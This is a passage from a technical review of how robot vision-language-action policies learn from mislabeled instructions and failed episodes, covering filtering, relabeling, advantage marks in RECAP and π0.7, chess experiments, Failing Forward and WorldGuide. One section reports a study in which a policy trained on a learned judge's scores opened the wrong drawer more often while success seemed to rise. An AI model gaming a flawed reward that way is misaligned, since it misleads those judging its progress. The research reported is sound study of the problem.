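These results make the gain on Spatial look more doubtful. A policy trained without instructions succeeded there 90.2% of the time, although Holk and colleagues count Spatial among the suites where language is needed. SmolVLA may still rely on the instructions there, or the gain may be noise.

### Damage that the standard test misses

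The unfiltered policy tied for the best score on LIBERO-Object, but its labels had done harm that was visible on CF-Object. CF-Object keeps the soup scene but changes the instruction to name another object, such as the milk. Holk and colleagues based it on a design from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). All four filters raised success on CF-Object, and MMPF roughly doubled it, from 15.0% to 30.9%. This makes sense because an episode of fetching soup labeled "milk" demonstrates the same error that CF-Object tests for.

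After MMPF filtering, the policy grasped the named object in 41.4% of trials, up from 28.3%, and the scene's usual object in 14.3%, down from 40.3%. The language-following rate of Wilcox and colleagues, calculated from grasps instead of completed tasks, rose from 41% to 74%.

Even so, the filtered policy failed more than two thirds of the CF-Object trials, and accurate labels alone probably can't fix that. When Jiang and colleagues named a different visible object in LIBERO-Object scenes, π0.5 went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials and the named one in 13.0%. On a real robot the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. A linear classifier could still identify the named object almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the instruction. This is not very surprising, since the classifier reads the positions of the instruction's own words, but it shows that the model had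 not lost the name there. Fine-tuning had also made these representations vary more with the scene and less with the named object.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar split between suites. When the instruction was changed on Goal, π0.5 often performed another task from its demonstrations, whereas on Long it usually kept performing the task associated with the scene.

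In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to datasets that contain too few different tasks for similar observations, so a policy can predict the actions without using the instruction. They measure the instruction's influence as the mutual information between instruction and action, given the observation. This is zero when each scene has only one task, however accurate the labels are. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Mislabeling 30% of episodes evenly across the other nine tasks reduces it to about 1.5 bits.

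Their remedy is to add tasks to the scenes a dataset already has. Given a moment in a recording, a VLM proposes something else the robot could do there, such as putting the corn on the plate instead of in the pot. A simpler policy then generates a short sequence of matching actions, which becomes an alternative ending. In real-robot manipulation tests, training on these endings doubled the success rate when distractor objects were present and made little difference when they weren't.

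Training on CAST's navigation data improved instruction following even though human judges rated only about 70% of its alternative instructions as accurate. This may be because, by the mutual-information estimate, labels for ten tasks still carry more information about the action when 30% of them are wrong than perfect labels for one task.

### Relabeling the mismatches on real robots

Holk and colleagues also compared removing flagged episodes with giving them the label MMPF proposed. They randomly mislabeled 30% of 1,260 real-robot demonstrations of focusing on, navigating to, picking up or placing a mug or a paper. Policies based on π0.5 then succeeded in 59 of 80 rollouts without filtering, 63 with MMPF filtering and 72 with MMPF relabeling.

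Filtering and no filtering differ by only four rollouts, which could easily be chance. Relabeling has a clearer lead, which the placing results probably explain. The policy placed the object in 10 of 20 rollouts without filtering, 8 with filtering and 13 with relabeling. Placing takes precise control, so losing good demonstrations probably hurts it most.

Relabeling helps only if the new labels are right, though. On a second dataset, with a bottle and a mug, relabeling with MMPF raised success from 62.5% to 77.5%, while relabeling with Confident Learning lowered it to 60.0%. MMPF proposed the correct label for 97.9% of the mismatches it found, compared with 67.2% for Confident Learning.

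### How natural failures differ

Holk and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the motion that belonged to each scene, whereas a failed rollout keeps its instruction and contains the wrong motion. On LIBERO-Object, a policy could avoid the effect of wrong labels by ignoring the instruction, because every episode in the soup scene showed the robot fetching soup. If the robot had instead fetched milk in 30% of those episodes, ignoring the instruction wouldn't have helped, since the policy would have copied the milk episodes too. The finding that wrong labels do little harm where the scene reveals the task therefore applies to annotation errors, and is not evidence that failed rollouts can safely be kept under their original instruction.

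Natural failures also tend to look right for longer. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from failures, describes a robot that misses a bowl and then carries its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In work on FailPatch, Yu and colleagues treat the part of a failed rollout before the error as reliable behavior, and use a VLM to find where the error begins. The VLM's estimate was within one action chunk of a human's in 80% of 200 simulated failures. Some rollouts never go visibly wrong. When a plausible attempt ran out of time, annotators for *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector, marked the failure at the very end.

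*Robometer* (2026) is a model that estimates progress toward the instructed task. Its estimate rises and then falls sharply when the robot drops an object, but stays low throughout when the robot smoothly does something other than the instructed task.

MMPF compresses each camera's whole recording into one vector, so the vectors for the missed-bowl episode would probably be close to those of successful episodes. Most of its neighbors would have the intended task's label, and MMPF would keep the episode. MMPF is more likely to catch another failure from *LIBERO-RECOVER*, in which a robot told to open the top drawer makes a placing motion near the plate.

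Holk and colleagues leave naturally occurring label errors to future work. Some of these errors are of a different kind, such as the instruction "lerobot_test", which *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports in crowd-sourced data. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a VLM asked to describe a failure will usually supply some instruction, even when the robot only moved by accident.

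## π*0.6 and π0.7: keeping the intended task and marking how it went

Physical Intelligence keeps failed episodes in its training data under their original instructions. It adds text describing how well the robot did, and sets that text to the best value when running the trained policy. For π*0.6 (November 2025), a second network calculates a label for each action. For π0.7 (April 2026), people rate the episodes and flag mistakes.

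### RECAP: from one outcome to a mark on each action

The error that causes a failure often happens well before the problem is visible. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot gripping a portafilter, the handled part of an espresso machine that holds the coffee, at a bad angle. The problem appears only later, when the robot tries to insert the portafilter. A success flag for the whole episode doesn't separate the bad grasp from the sound actions around it.

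The company designed its training method for π*0.6 to locate such actions. The method is called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), where RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. It works like this:

1. Run the current policy on the task, and have people label each episode a success or a failure. In some episodes, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
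2. Turn the outcome into rewards. Each timestep costs 1, and a failure adds a large penalty at the end. From any point in a successful episode, the total still to come is minus the number of steps left.
3. Train a value function, a separate network that predicts this total from the camera images and the instruction.
4. Calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better the next 50 timesteps (one second) went than the value function predicted.
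5. Reduce the advantage to a yes or no by checking whether it exceeds a threshold.
6. Train the policy on all the data, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra text input.

The value function scales the totals for each task to between −1 and 0, divides that range into 201 bins and outputs a probability for each bin. A shaky grasp can therefore get some probability of a quick finish and some of a failure. The average over the bins is the prediction V, and

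advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(observation 50 steps later, instruction) − V(observation now, instruction)

Suppose that, before scaling, the value function predicts 400 remaining steps now and 340 after 50 more steps. The advantage is −50 − 340 + 400 = 10, because the robot made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50. A slow stretch gets a negative advantage even if the episode succeeds.

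Physical Intelligence generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the rollout data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded often but worked slowly, it marked only about 10% as positive, so a positive mark depends on speed as well as success.

The company marks every human corrective action as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that experts always correct well, although the company concedes that taking over a moving robot is disruptive and that the quality of corrections varies. The robot's own actions in the same episode can stay in the data with their calculated marks. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot for shops, adopts the same rule for corrections.

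Before these steps, Physical Intelligence pretrained both networks on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with advantage marks. It then fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of one task, all marked positive, and used the fine-tuned policy to collect the first rollouts.

### The formula for the improved policy

Write a for the action, o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction and p for frequencies in the data. RECAP aims for this policy:

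improved policy(a | o, ℓ) ∝ p(a | o, ℓ) × [p(a | o, ℓ, positive) / p(a | o, ℓ)]^β

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability that an action counts as an improvement, so the formula makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. In theory, the resulting policy performs at least as well as the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. Physical Intelligence leaves the mark out of 30% of training examples so that one network can learn both distributions in the ratio.

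With β = 1, the formula reduces to p(a | o, ℓ, positive). In theory, this has the same effect as filtering the data, like a success flag, but it filters single actions instead of whole episodes.

With β above 1, the negative examples also matter. In the running example of 100 attempts at a cup, the robot heads for the cup in 88 episodes and for the sponge in 12. If an imperfect network with the positive mark still heads for the sponge 3% of the time, setting β = 2 gives weights of 0.97² / 0.88 ≈ 1.07 for the cup and 0.03² / 0.12 = 0.0075 for the sponge, which reduces the sponge's share to about 0.7%. This correction is possible only because the network also learned how often the robot heads for the sponge without the mark.

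Physical Intelligence mostly uses β = 1 and relies on the threshold instead. It found that a high β can make the robot's motions too extreme and aggressive, so it raises β only to moderate values, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where that helps.

### Advantages in the cup example

To see what the marks do, we can treat the value as the chance of success, ignore time, and assume that none of the 60 successes includes a recovery.

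| What the robot does | Episodes | Chance of success before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the cup | 88 | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Heads for the sponge | 12 | 60% | 0% | −60 |
| Grasps the cup | 68 | 68% | 88% | +20 |
| Misses the cup | 20 | 68% | 0% | −68 |
| Puts the cup in the bowl | 60 | 88% | 100% | +12 |
| Drops the cup | 8 | 88% | 0% | −88 |
| Picks up the sponge | 12 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

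The 8 episodes with a drop now have positive marks on the good approach and grasp and a negative mark on the release. Marking these parts separately may be why advantage marks can work better than the whole-episode marks that did badly in the FailPatch test.

The marks work less well for the sponge episodes. Heading for the sponge gets a clearly negative mark, but failure is certain after that, so picking up the sponge doesn't lower the value any further and its advantage is zero. Real predictions are noisy, so some of these pickups could land above the threshold. They would be the only positive examples from that view, so a policy that imitated them perfectly would always pick up the sponge there, just as it would with no marks. If every pickup lands below the threshold, the policy has no positive example for that view and has to extrapolate. A human correction provides one, because if the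 operator takes over above the sponge and moves to the cup, that motion counts as positive.

### What the method gained

Physical Intelligence tested π*0.6 on a two-armed robot, with throughput (successful completions per hour) as the main measure. The table below shows gains over a policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task, except for the last row, which shows a final success rate.

| Task | Episodes collected | Result |
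|---|---|---|
| Making espresso | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; success above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600 autonomous, 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Throughput fell after the first round, then reached double |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 autonomous in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after one round |
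| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 600 in each of two rounds | 97% success |

The size of the espresso gain is unclear. Physical Intelligence reports in the paper that failures fell by about half, but on its website it reports that the success rate more than doubled. The final success rate was above 90%, so a doubling would mean that failures fell by at least a factor of five.

Folding T-shirts and shorts is the cleanest test of the marks because it involved no corrections. In the collar test, the robot at first often folded the shirt competently but with the collar facing down, which the company counted as a failure. These failures are the closest any of these tasks comes to a wrong-object success, and RECAP removed nearly all of them. According to the paper's main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes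 for this test, so the marks may not account for all of it.

None of these experiments trained the same policy with the failures removed, or with the failures kept but unmarked. The nearest comparison is with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates high-advantage actions strongly and mostly ignores the rest. On T-shirts and shorts, with the same robot data, its policies succeeded reasonably often but were much slower. It started from a model pretrained without advantage marks, which may explain part of the gap.

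### A direct comparison with filtering

O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, compared marking episodes with filtering out failures. Starting from a fine-tuned π0.5, they collected 50 rollouts per task and trained one policy on only the successes and another on all the rollouts, with RECAP-style marks but no human corrections. They tested both on LIBERO-10 and on LIBERO-plus, which changes one aspect of the tasks at a time.

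| Test | Before rollouts | Successes only | All, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 94.8% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Changed camera | 41.5% | 41.2% | 61.9% |
| Noisy images | 59.8% | 59.5% | 76.1% |
| Changed layout | 77.8% | 77.5% | 64.0% |
| Changed instruction wording | 76.6% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| Average, including three other changes | 75.1% | 74.8% | 77.2% |

Filtering added nothing, while the marks helped a lot when the images changed. But the marked policy lost 11 points when the instructions were worded differently. Average success therefore doesn't show that the mapping from instruction to behavior got worse.

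O'Mahoney and Havoutis attribute this drop, and the one for changed layouts, to advantage conditioning on this dataset, because a version with a different reward had almost the same drops. They suggest that these changes leave the scene looking familiar while altering the correct behavior. That makes sense for layouts, but rewording an instruction doesn't normally change the correct behavior. The policy may have come to depend more on the exact wording of its training instructions, but filtering used the same wording and lost only 3 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the drop.

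On two real-robot tasks, the marks raised average success from 44% to 60%. Most of the gain came from unplugging a network cable, where successes rose from 23 to 36 out of 50. Successes at removing a pen lid rose from 21 to 24, which could be due to chance. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) found no measurable gain from such marks in robotic chess, but it left out both the marked pretraining and the human corrections.

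### Can the value function recognize the wrong object?

RECAP's value function receives the instruction as input, so the same image of a gripper over a sponge can have a low value for "put the cup in the bowl" and a high one for "put the sponge in the bowl". But when Physical Intelligence specializes the model for one task, all the episodes are attempts at that task. This data doesn't train the value function to distinguish between instructions, so that ability has to come from pretraining.

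General-purpose judges can be bad at this. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of several, using Robometer scores as the reward. Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, with an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its AUROC was only 0.54 when separating successes from episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer.

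| Reward used in training | Success on a real robot | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's scores taught the policy to open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. The training would appear to have worked if judged only by the success rate.

RECAP is probably less vulnerable and closer to the last row, because its value function trains on outcomes labeled by people. But the value function also has to detect a wrong object partway through an episode, before the outcome is known. Luo and colleagues didn't test RECAP.

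The advantage mark also can't correct a wrong choice of subtask. Before it acts, π*0.6 writes a short text naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup". Physical Intelligence puts the mark after this text, so the mark affects the actions but not the subtask. If the model has wrongly written "pick up the sponge", asking for a positive advantage may only make the robot pick up the sponge more efficiently.

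### π0.7: speed, quality and mistakes

With π*0.6, the company trained a specialist model for each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single general model that learns from demonstrations of mixed quality, including failures, and from rollouts of earlier policies. Some of those rollouts came from π*0.6 during RECAP training.

The model's prompt contains the overall task and the current subtask, along with three fields that Ai and colleagues call episode metadata:

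- Speed is the length of the episode in timesteps, rounded to the nearest 500. It comes directly from the recording.
- Quality is a score from 1 to 5 for how well the robot did in the episode as a whole. Human annotators assign it.
- Mistake is true or false for each segment of the episode. Human annotators assign this too, and Ai and colleagues describe their labeling as coarse.

In one example, the task is to peel vegetables, the subtask is to pick up the peeler, and the fields are speed 8000, quality 5 and mistake false. Speed is given in timesteps, so 8000 means 160 seconds at 50 timesteps per second.

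In training, Ai and colleagues leave out all the metadata 15% of the time and each field separately 5% of the time. If these choices are independent, the model gets all three fields in about 73% of examples. When they run the robot, they always set quality to 5 and mistake to false. They set speed to the 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task, to prompt a fairly fast attempt.

The fields partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An attempt that the operator abandons after two seconds looks very fast, so the quality score is needed to mark it as bad. A low quality score applies to the good parts of a failed episode as well as the bad ones, and the mistake field separates them.

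This separation is imperfect at run time. The good grasp before a dropped cup may be labeled mistake false and quality 2, but the robot runs with mistake false and quality 5. Only about 4% of examples include the mistake field without the quality score, so to use that grasp the model has to generalize from one quality score to another.

### Removing the metadata or the rollouts

Ai and colleagues compared the full π0.7 model with two reduced versions on laundry, espresso and box tasks. One version was trained without metadata, so nothing marked which episodes were good and which were bad. The other kept the metadata but was trained without the autonomous evaluation episodes. The full model did better than both on every task, most clearly in throughput. The paper's text doesn't state the size of the gaps.

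The version without metadata is good evidence that marks help when the data is mixed. The version without evaluation episodes is harder to interpret, because removing those episodes takes away both failures and skillful rollouts by π*0.6. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's web account, credits the π*0.6 data for the general model's ability to match the specialists. The gain may come mostly from the good rollouts, in which case we could learn little from it about the value of failures.

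A better test varied the quality of the data. Ai and colleagues took human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts, ranked them by speed and fold quality, and made four training sets from the top 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. They trained two models from scratch on each set, one with metadata and one without.

In this experiment, performance with metadata kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the data fell, so keeping all the demonstrations worked better than filtering out the worse ones. Without metadata, adding the worse demonstrations could make the model worse, so filtering could help.

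The result supports keeping slow and messy demonstrations. It doesn't cover wrong-object episodes, because all the demonstrators were presumably trying to fold the clothes they were asked to fold.

### The intended subtask or the actual one?

Ai and colleagues give failing to grasp an object and "performing the wrong subtask" as examples of mistakes. They annotated segments with detailed descriptions, which become the subtask text, but they don't say what the text contains when the robot does the wrong subtask. If the robot picks up the sponge instead of the cup, the annotator could write either "pick up the cup" or "pick up the sponge".

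If the text names the intended action, the policy learns that "pick up the cup" with mistake set to true can mean picking up the sponge. Setting mistake to false then steers the policy away from that behavior. The policy doesn't directly learn how to respond to "pick up the sponge".

If the text names the actual action, it is an achieved-outcome label, and the mistake field marks that action as the wrong step for the overall task. The policy learns to connect the word "sponge" with the sponge, but with mistake set to true, which nobody uses at run time. A user who asks for the sponge benefits only if the policy generalizes the skill to mistake set to false.

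Annotators may even mix the two kinds of label. They would more naturally label a failed grasp "pick up the cup" than "close the gripper beside the cup", but when the robot smoothly picks up the sponge, describing what happened is just as easy as writing down the goal.

Under either convention, a wrong-object success is mainly an example of what to avoid. The 12 sponge episodes contain some of the most skillful motion among the 40 failures. But their overall task still mentions the cup and their sponge segments are still labeled as mistakes, a prompt nobody would use to run the robot. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* describes the alternative of giving such an episode a new instruction and counting it as a success.

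π0.7 does learn from actual outcomes in one way. Some of its prompts include subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a little later. A separate model generates some of these images, and the rest are real frames from later in the same recording. For a sponge episode, a real frame can show the sponge in the gripper, which makes it an achieved-outcome label in picture form, whatever the text says. Ai and colleagues add subgoal images to 25% of training examples, and they leave out the subtask text in 30% of those.

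These images also helped π0.7 follow unusual instructions. In one test, Ai and colleagues asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the training data only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than earlier models, but the subgoal images were critical to its success. In another test, it put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin when asked, again doing better than earlier models.

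Neither test isolates the effect of the marks, because π0.7 also had more varied data and more detailed subtask text than its predecessors. Ai and colleagues report results for the version without metadata only on tasks where speed and dexterity were the main difficulty. It is therefore still unknown whether marking failures improves or weakens instruction following in π0.7. The drop that O'Mahoney and Havoutis measured with reworded instructions is a good reason to test this.

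## Whether failed episodes help: robotic chess, a separate failure model and a world model

Physical Intelligence never compared training on marked failures with removing them. Kripner and Straka made that comparison in a simulated chess task, where tests are easy to run, and found no measurable benefit from keeping the failures. Two other projects report gains from using failures, but neither trains its main action model on the failed actions.

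### Moving a king between named squares

In the chess task, a low-cost arm moves a king on an otherwise empty board, following an instruction such as "Move the king from e4 to a5". The squares are 31 mm wide, and the king's base is 20 mm wide. A grasp a few millimeters off center knocks the king over, so a failed attempt can look almost exactly like a successful one until the last moment.

Kripner and Straka built a simulated copy of the arm and board, with a scripted expert that imitates a human operator's errors and corrections. They fine-tuned π0.5 on the expert's successful episodes and gave each policy 1,000 test trials. A trial succeeds if the king ends upright with its center in the right square and the arm returns to rest. With 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 percentage points.

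They then collected the policy's own rollouts in two rounds. In the smaller round, a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations, with a 32% success rate, produced 1,000 rollouts, or roughly 320 successes and 680 failures. In the larger round, a policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations, with a 60% success rate, produced 10,000 rollouts. New policies started again from the original π0.5 and trained on the demonstrations plus the rollouts, in one of four ways:

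- Filtered behavior cloning adds only the successful rollouts.
- Advantage conditioning adds all the rollouts and marks each frame using a value function, as in RECAP. Every demonstration frame counts as positive, as do 72% of the frames in successful rollouts and 48% of those in failed ones.
- The cross-fitted version marks each half of the episodes with a value function trained only on the other half, so the value function can't just remember how an episode ended.
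- Outcome labels give each frame the result of its whole episode, positive for a success and negative for a failure.

The results below are from the smaller round, after 79,000 training updates.

| Training data and marks | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Filtered behavior cloning | 32.9% |
| Advantage conditioning | 30.0% |
| Advantage conditioning, cross-fitted | 31.3% |
| Outcome labels | 29.8% |

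After 165,000 updates, filtering reached 34%, the demonstrations alone 32%, and the three marked versions 29–32%. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

Even a normal benefit from the successful rollouts would be hard to detect here. Going from 1,000 to about 3,200 demonstrations raised success by 8 points. If gains grow with the logarithm of dataset size, 320 extra successes should add about 2 points, which is what filtering gained after 165,000 updates. So the successful rollouts may have been about as useful as demonstrations, but there is no sign that the 680 failures added anything beyond that.

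The larger round is a weaker test than its size suggests, because neither policy had completed one pass through its data. With outcome labels, the policy reached 46% after 79,000 updates, compared with 48% for demonstrations alone, but one pass through the 10,000 demonstrations takes 165,000 updates. In the demonstration experiments, a smaller dataset did as well as a larger one until training had completed a pass through the smaller one, so extra episodes of any kind would probably not have helped by 79,000 updates.

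### The policy uses the mark, but the failures don't help

Kripner and Straka also tested the policy trained with outcome labels by giving it different marks at run time. It succeeded in 30% of trials with the positive mark, 26% with no mark and 24% with the negative mark. The gap between 30% and 24% is too large to plausibly be chance, so the policy learned to use the mark. But a policy trained on the demonstrations alone also succeeds in 30% of trials. The positive mark may have kept the failed episodes from hurting the policy without making them useful to it.

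Strengthening the mark's effect didn't help much either. Success was 31% with RECAP's guidance strength β set to 1.5 and 23% with β set to 2.5.

The 24% success rate is surprisingly high. All the episodes with a negative mark failed, so an ideal clone should always fail when given that mark. The failed motions may have been so close to successful ones that the network barely separated them.

The mark may also have had too little influence on the actions. RECAP puts it in the text prompt, so it reaches the action generator only through the language model. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) kept the marks the same and changed only where they entered the model. Feeding the mark directly into each layer of the action generator raised success from 70% to 90% at stacking bowls and from 40% to 56.7% at hanging a key. With 30 trials per policy, those gains are only six and five extra successes.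 The training data consisted of successful episodes with clumsy retries, so the experiment didn't test whether a better-placed mark would make complete failures useful.

Errors in the value function probably don't explain the chess result, because outcome labels don't use a value function and they did no better. The value function's marks on failures may still have been poor, since its predictions were off by about 25 seconds on unseen failures, compared with about 7 seconds on unseen successes.

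Kripner and Straka point out that they studied one task with a single training run per setting, and without RECAP's marked pretraining. An automatic coach replaced RECAP's human corrections, passing control to the scripted expert when the king tilted or slid, when a grasp missed, or when a simulation of the next actions predicted a fall. Advantage conditioning on about 1,000 coached rollouts reached 35% on the harder of two test sets, compared with 30% for demonstrations alone. On the easier set, it reached 46%, compared with 50% for demonstrations alone. With one run per setting, these differences could come from the random seed.

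### Kings on the wrong square

None of the four methods relabels an episode with the square the king reached when that square was the wrong one. Relabeling would be easy in simulation, because the software tracks the king's position. If the robot should have moved the king from e4 to a5 but left it standing on b5, the episode shows how to follow "Move the king from e4 to b5".

Kripner and Straka don't give the share of failures that were misplacements, but it was probably small. They report that most failures after a grip were toppled kings, which occurred in about a third of all trials. These failures have no achieved-outcome label that a user would want. If the one-third figure applies to the policy with 60% success, wrong squares, missed grasps and timeouts together account for only about 7% of its trials.

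Some misplaced kings would also make poor demonstrations. A king whose center is 1 mm over the line counts as on the neighboring square, but it stands on the edge. A policy trained on many such placements would learn to put kings near the lines.

### A second action generator that learns only failures

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) adds a second action generator to π0.5 and trains it only on failed rollouts. π0.5's original generator produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. The second generator makes the model about 13% larger. Both generators share the VLM that processes the images and the instruction.

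At each refinement step, the original generator predicts a direction s, and the failure generator predicts a direction f. The policy then moves along

s − λf, where λ = α(1 − cos(s, f))

When the two directions agree, the cosine is 1, so λ is zero and the failure generator has no effect. When they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the policy subtracts f with strength α, which is 1 in the main experiments.

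This adjustment matters because failed episodes contain a lot of good motion. In 28 of the 40 failed episodes in the cup example, the robot starts by heading for the cup. Steering away from failures with a fixed strength would also push the robot away from the cup. With the adaptive rule, the push should stay small during the approach and grow when the failed motion diverges, such as when the gripper opens too early.

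Zheng and colleagues tested this on five tasks in the ManiSkill simulator, with 150 trials per task. They used 1,500 successes, 1,500 failures, and 1,000 corrected episodes in which a motion planner continued from a failure and completed the task. The table shows their results averaged over the five tasks.

| Training and steering | Average success |
|---|---|
| Successes only | 56.0% |
| Successes and corrected episodes | 70.0% |
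| The same, plus a failure generator with fixed steering | 74.0% |
| The same, plus a failure generator with adaptive steering | 80.3% |
| One generator, with "success:" or "failure:" before the instruction | 66.0% |

The version with one generator is the closest to the chess experiment with outcome labels. It did worse than training without the raw failures, although the 4-point gap could be due to chance. Marking whole episodes also worked badly in the FailPatch test. Giving the failures their own generator worked much better, probably because the failed actions no longer affected the weights that produce successful actions.

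The gain from steering is fairly convincing. When Zheng and colleagues switched steering on and off in the same trained model, with the same starting positions, successes at lifting a peg rose from 120 to 136 out of 150. Successes rose from 84 to 107 on a longer task with a can and a banana, and from 25 to 46 out of 50 on a real arm picking up a yellow cube. However, they did not test a second generator trained on ordinary successes, so part of the gain could come from combining two predictions in this way rather than from the failures.

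Corrected episodes helped more than steering when the scenes were unfamiliar. On three tasks with new objects or clutter, corrected episodes raised average success from 13.8% to 49.8%, and adaptive steering raised it further to 58.2%. A failed rollout can thus be most useful as the starting point for a demonstration of how to recover. Neither corrected episodes nor steering solves every kind of change. In LIBERO-PRO's long tasks with objects moved, the steered policy succeeded only 8.2% of the time.

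This design needs the intended-task label because the failure generator also receives the instruction. It learns from the 12 sponge episodes that moving toward the sponge is a mistake when the instruction is about the cup. It would learn much less with the vague prompts in DROID's failure folder.

This protection can fail when the gripper is already over the sponge and the main generator has learned from other, correctly labeled episodes to pick up sponges. If the main generator then ignores the word "cup", the two generators agree, λ drops to zero and the robot picks up the sponge.

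Zheng and colleagues examined 424 failed attempts. Of these, 63% were failed grasps, 23% involved no real attempt at the task and only 5% involved the wrong object, so relabeling would have made few of the failures usable.

### WorldGuide: using failures to predict outcomes

Failed episodes can also help train a world model, as with DROID's failures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, train one that predicts compressed image features instead of video, then use it to guide a VLA. Their method has three stages:

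1. Train the world model on successes and failures. For LIBERO, they used about 2,000 of each. The failures came from disturbed simulations and from partly trained policies.
2. Have a VLM mark when each failure began. Pair segments of successful episodes with similar-looking segments around a failure in the same task, and train the world model to push the predicted futures apart.
3. Freeze the world model and train the VLA to imitate expert demonstrations, with an added reward. The reward is higher when the predicted result of the VLA's action is closer to frames from a successful demonstration of the same task.

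The loss in the last stage is

loss = imitation loss − 0.1 × reward

The failures affect the policy only through the reward. After training, the robot runs without the world model, so the method doesn't slow it down.

Liu and colleagues tested what the failures contributed on LIBERO, on RoboTwin, which simulates a two-armed robot, and on SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robot setups.

| World model used in training | RoboTwin | RoboTwin, randomized | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX |
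|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% | 97.5% | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| Successes and failures | 83.0% | 83.5% | 97.8% | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| With matched pairs as well | 85.7% | 86.1% | 98.4% | 72.0% | 64.8% |

Adding failures to the first stage raised success by 0.3 to 1.6 points, and matching them with successes added another 0.6 to 2.7 points. The gains are small, but both changes raised success in all five tests.

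Successes and failures have to be matched carefully. When Liu and colleagues paired successes with random failures from the same task, RoboTwin success fell to 78.3%, and to 77.1% with randomized scenes, below the policy with no world model. Random pairs differ in layout and progress as well as outcome, so the model can separate them without learning what caused the failure.

The real-robot evidence is weak. WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 trials, compared with 7 of 60 for π0.5, which could easily be chance.

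The intended-task label has no effect in the first stage of WorldGuide, because the world model receives no instruction. In the second stage, a sponge episode counts as a failure and is paired with cup successes because its intended task was to move the cup. The intended task is also needed to select the right demonstration for comparison when computing the reward.

### Which failures a world model needs

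World models trained mostly on successes tend to predict success even when the actions fail. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded robot actions in Ctrl-World, the world model trained on DROID. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, the model wrongly predicted success in 11 of 20 failed clips. Adding the policy's own successful and failed rollouts to the fine-tuning data reduced this to 1 of 20.

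Guo and colleagues then generated rollouts inside the improved world model and used a VLM to select those that fulfilled the instruction. They trained the policy on these and on real successes, which raised its success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. They attribute 11.6 points to the generated rollouts. The real failures improved the world model, but the policy was never trained to imitate them. The policy and the VLM used the instruction, but the world model didn't receive it.

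*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that failed episodes could improve a policy trained inside a world model, even though behavior cloning couldn't benefit from them.

The source of the failures can matter more than their number. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by releasing an object early, and ran the altered versions to see what happened. They compared these with the same number of fresh policy failures per task. After training on the altered demonstrations, the model assigned successful actions values that were on average 0.124 higher than those of failing ones, compared with only 0.014 higher after training on the policy failures.

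Xu and colleagues suggest this happens because, when each starting situation appears with only one action, the model can predict the outcome from the situation and ignore the action. Similarly, a policy can ignore the instruction in LIBERO scenes that appear with only one task. Altered demonstrations show different actions leading to different outcomes from the same start.

A model can also appear to recognize failures just because it gives low values to nearly all action sequences. On LIBERO-10, the improved model gave high values to only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also gave low values to 99.4% of successful ones. Even accurate overall success rates can hide errors. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that the one that best matched policies' success rates still had gaps in reproducing how those policies failed.

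Some world models also generate the robot's actions, which brings back the risk of imitating failures. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, Cosmos Policy, on altered grasps. Its successes out of 30 fell from 28 to 17 for opening a drawer and from 30 to 23 for closing a double door. When they still used the failures to train outcome prediction but stopped training the model to imitate the failed actions, it opened the drawer 20 times and closed the door all 30 times. Training four times as long on the original mixture also recovered most of the loss, with 26 and 29 successes.

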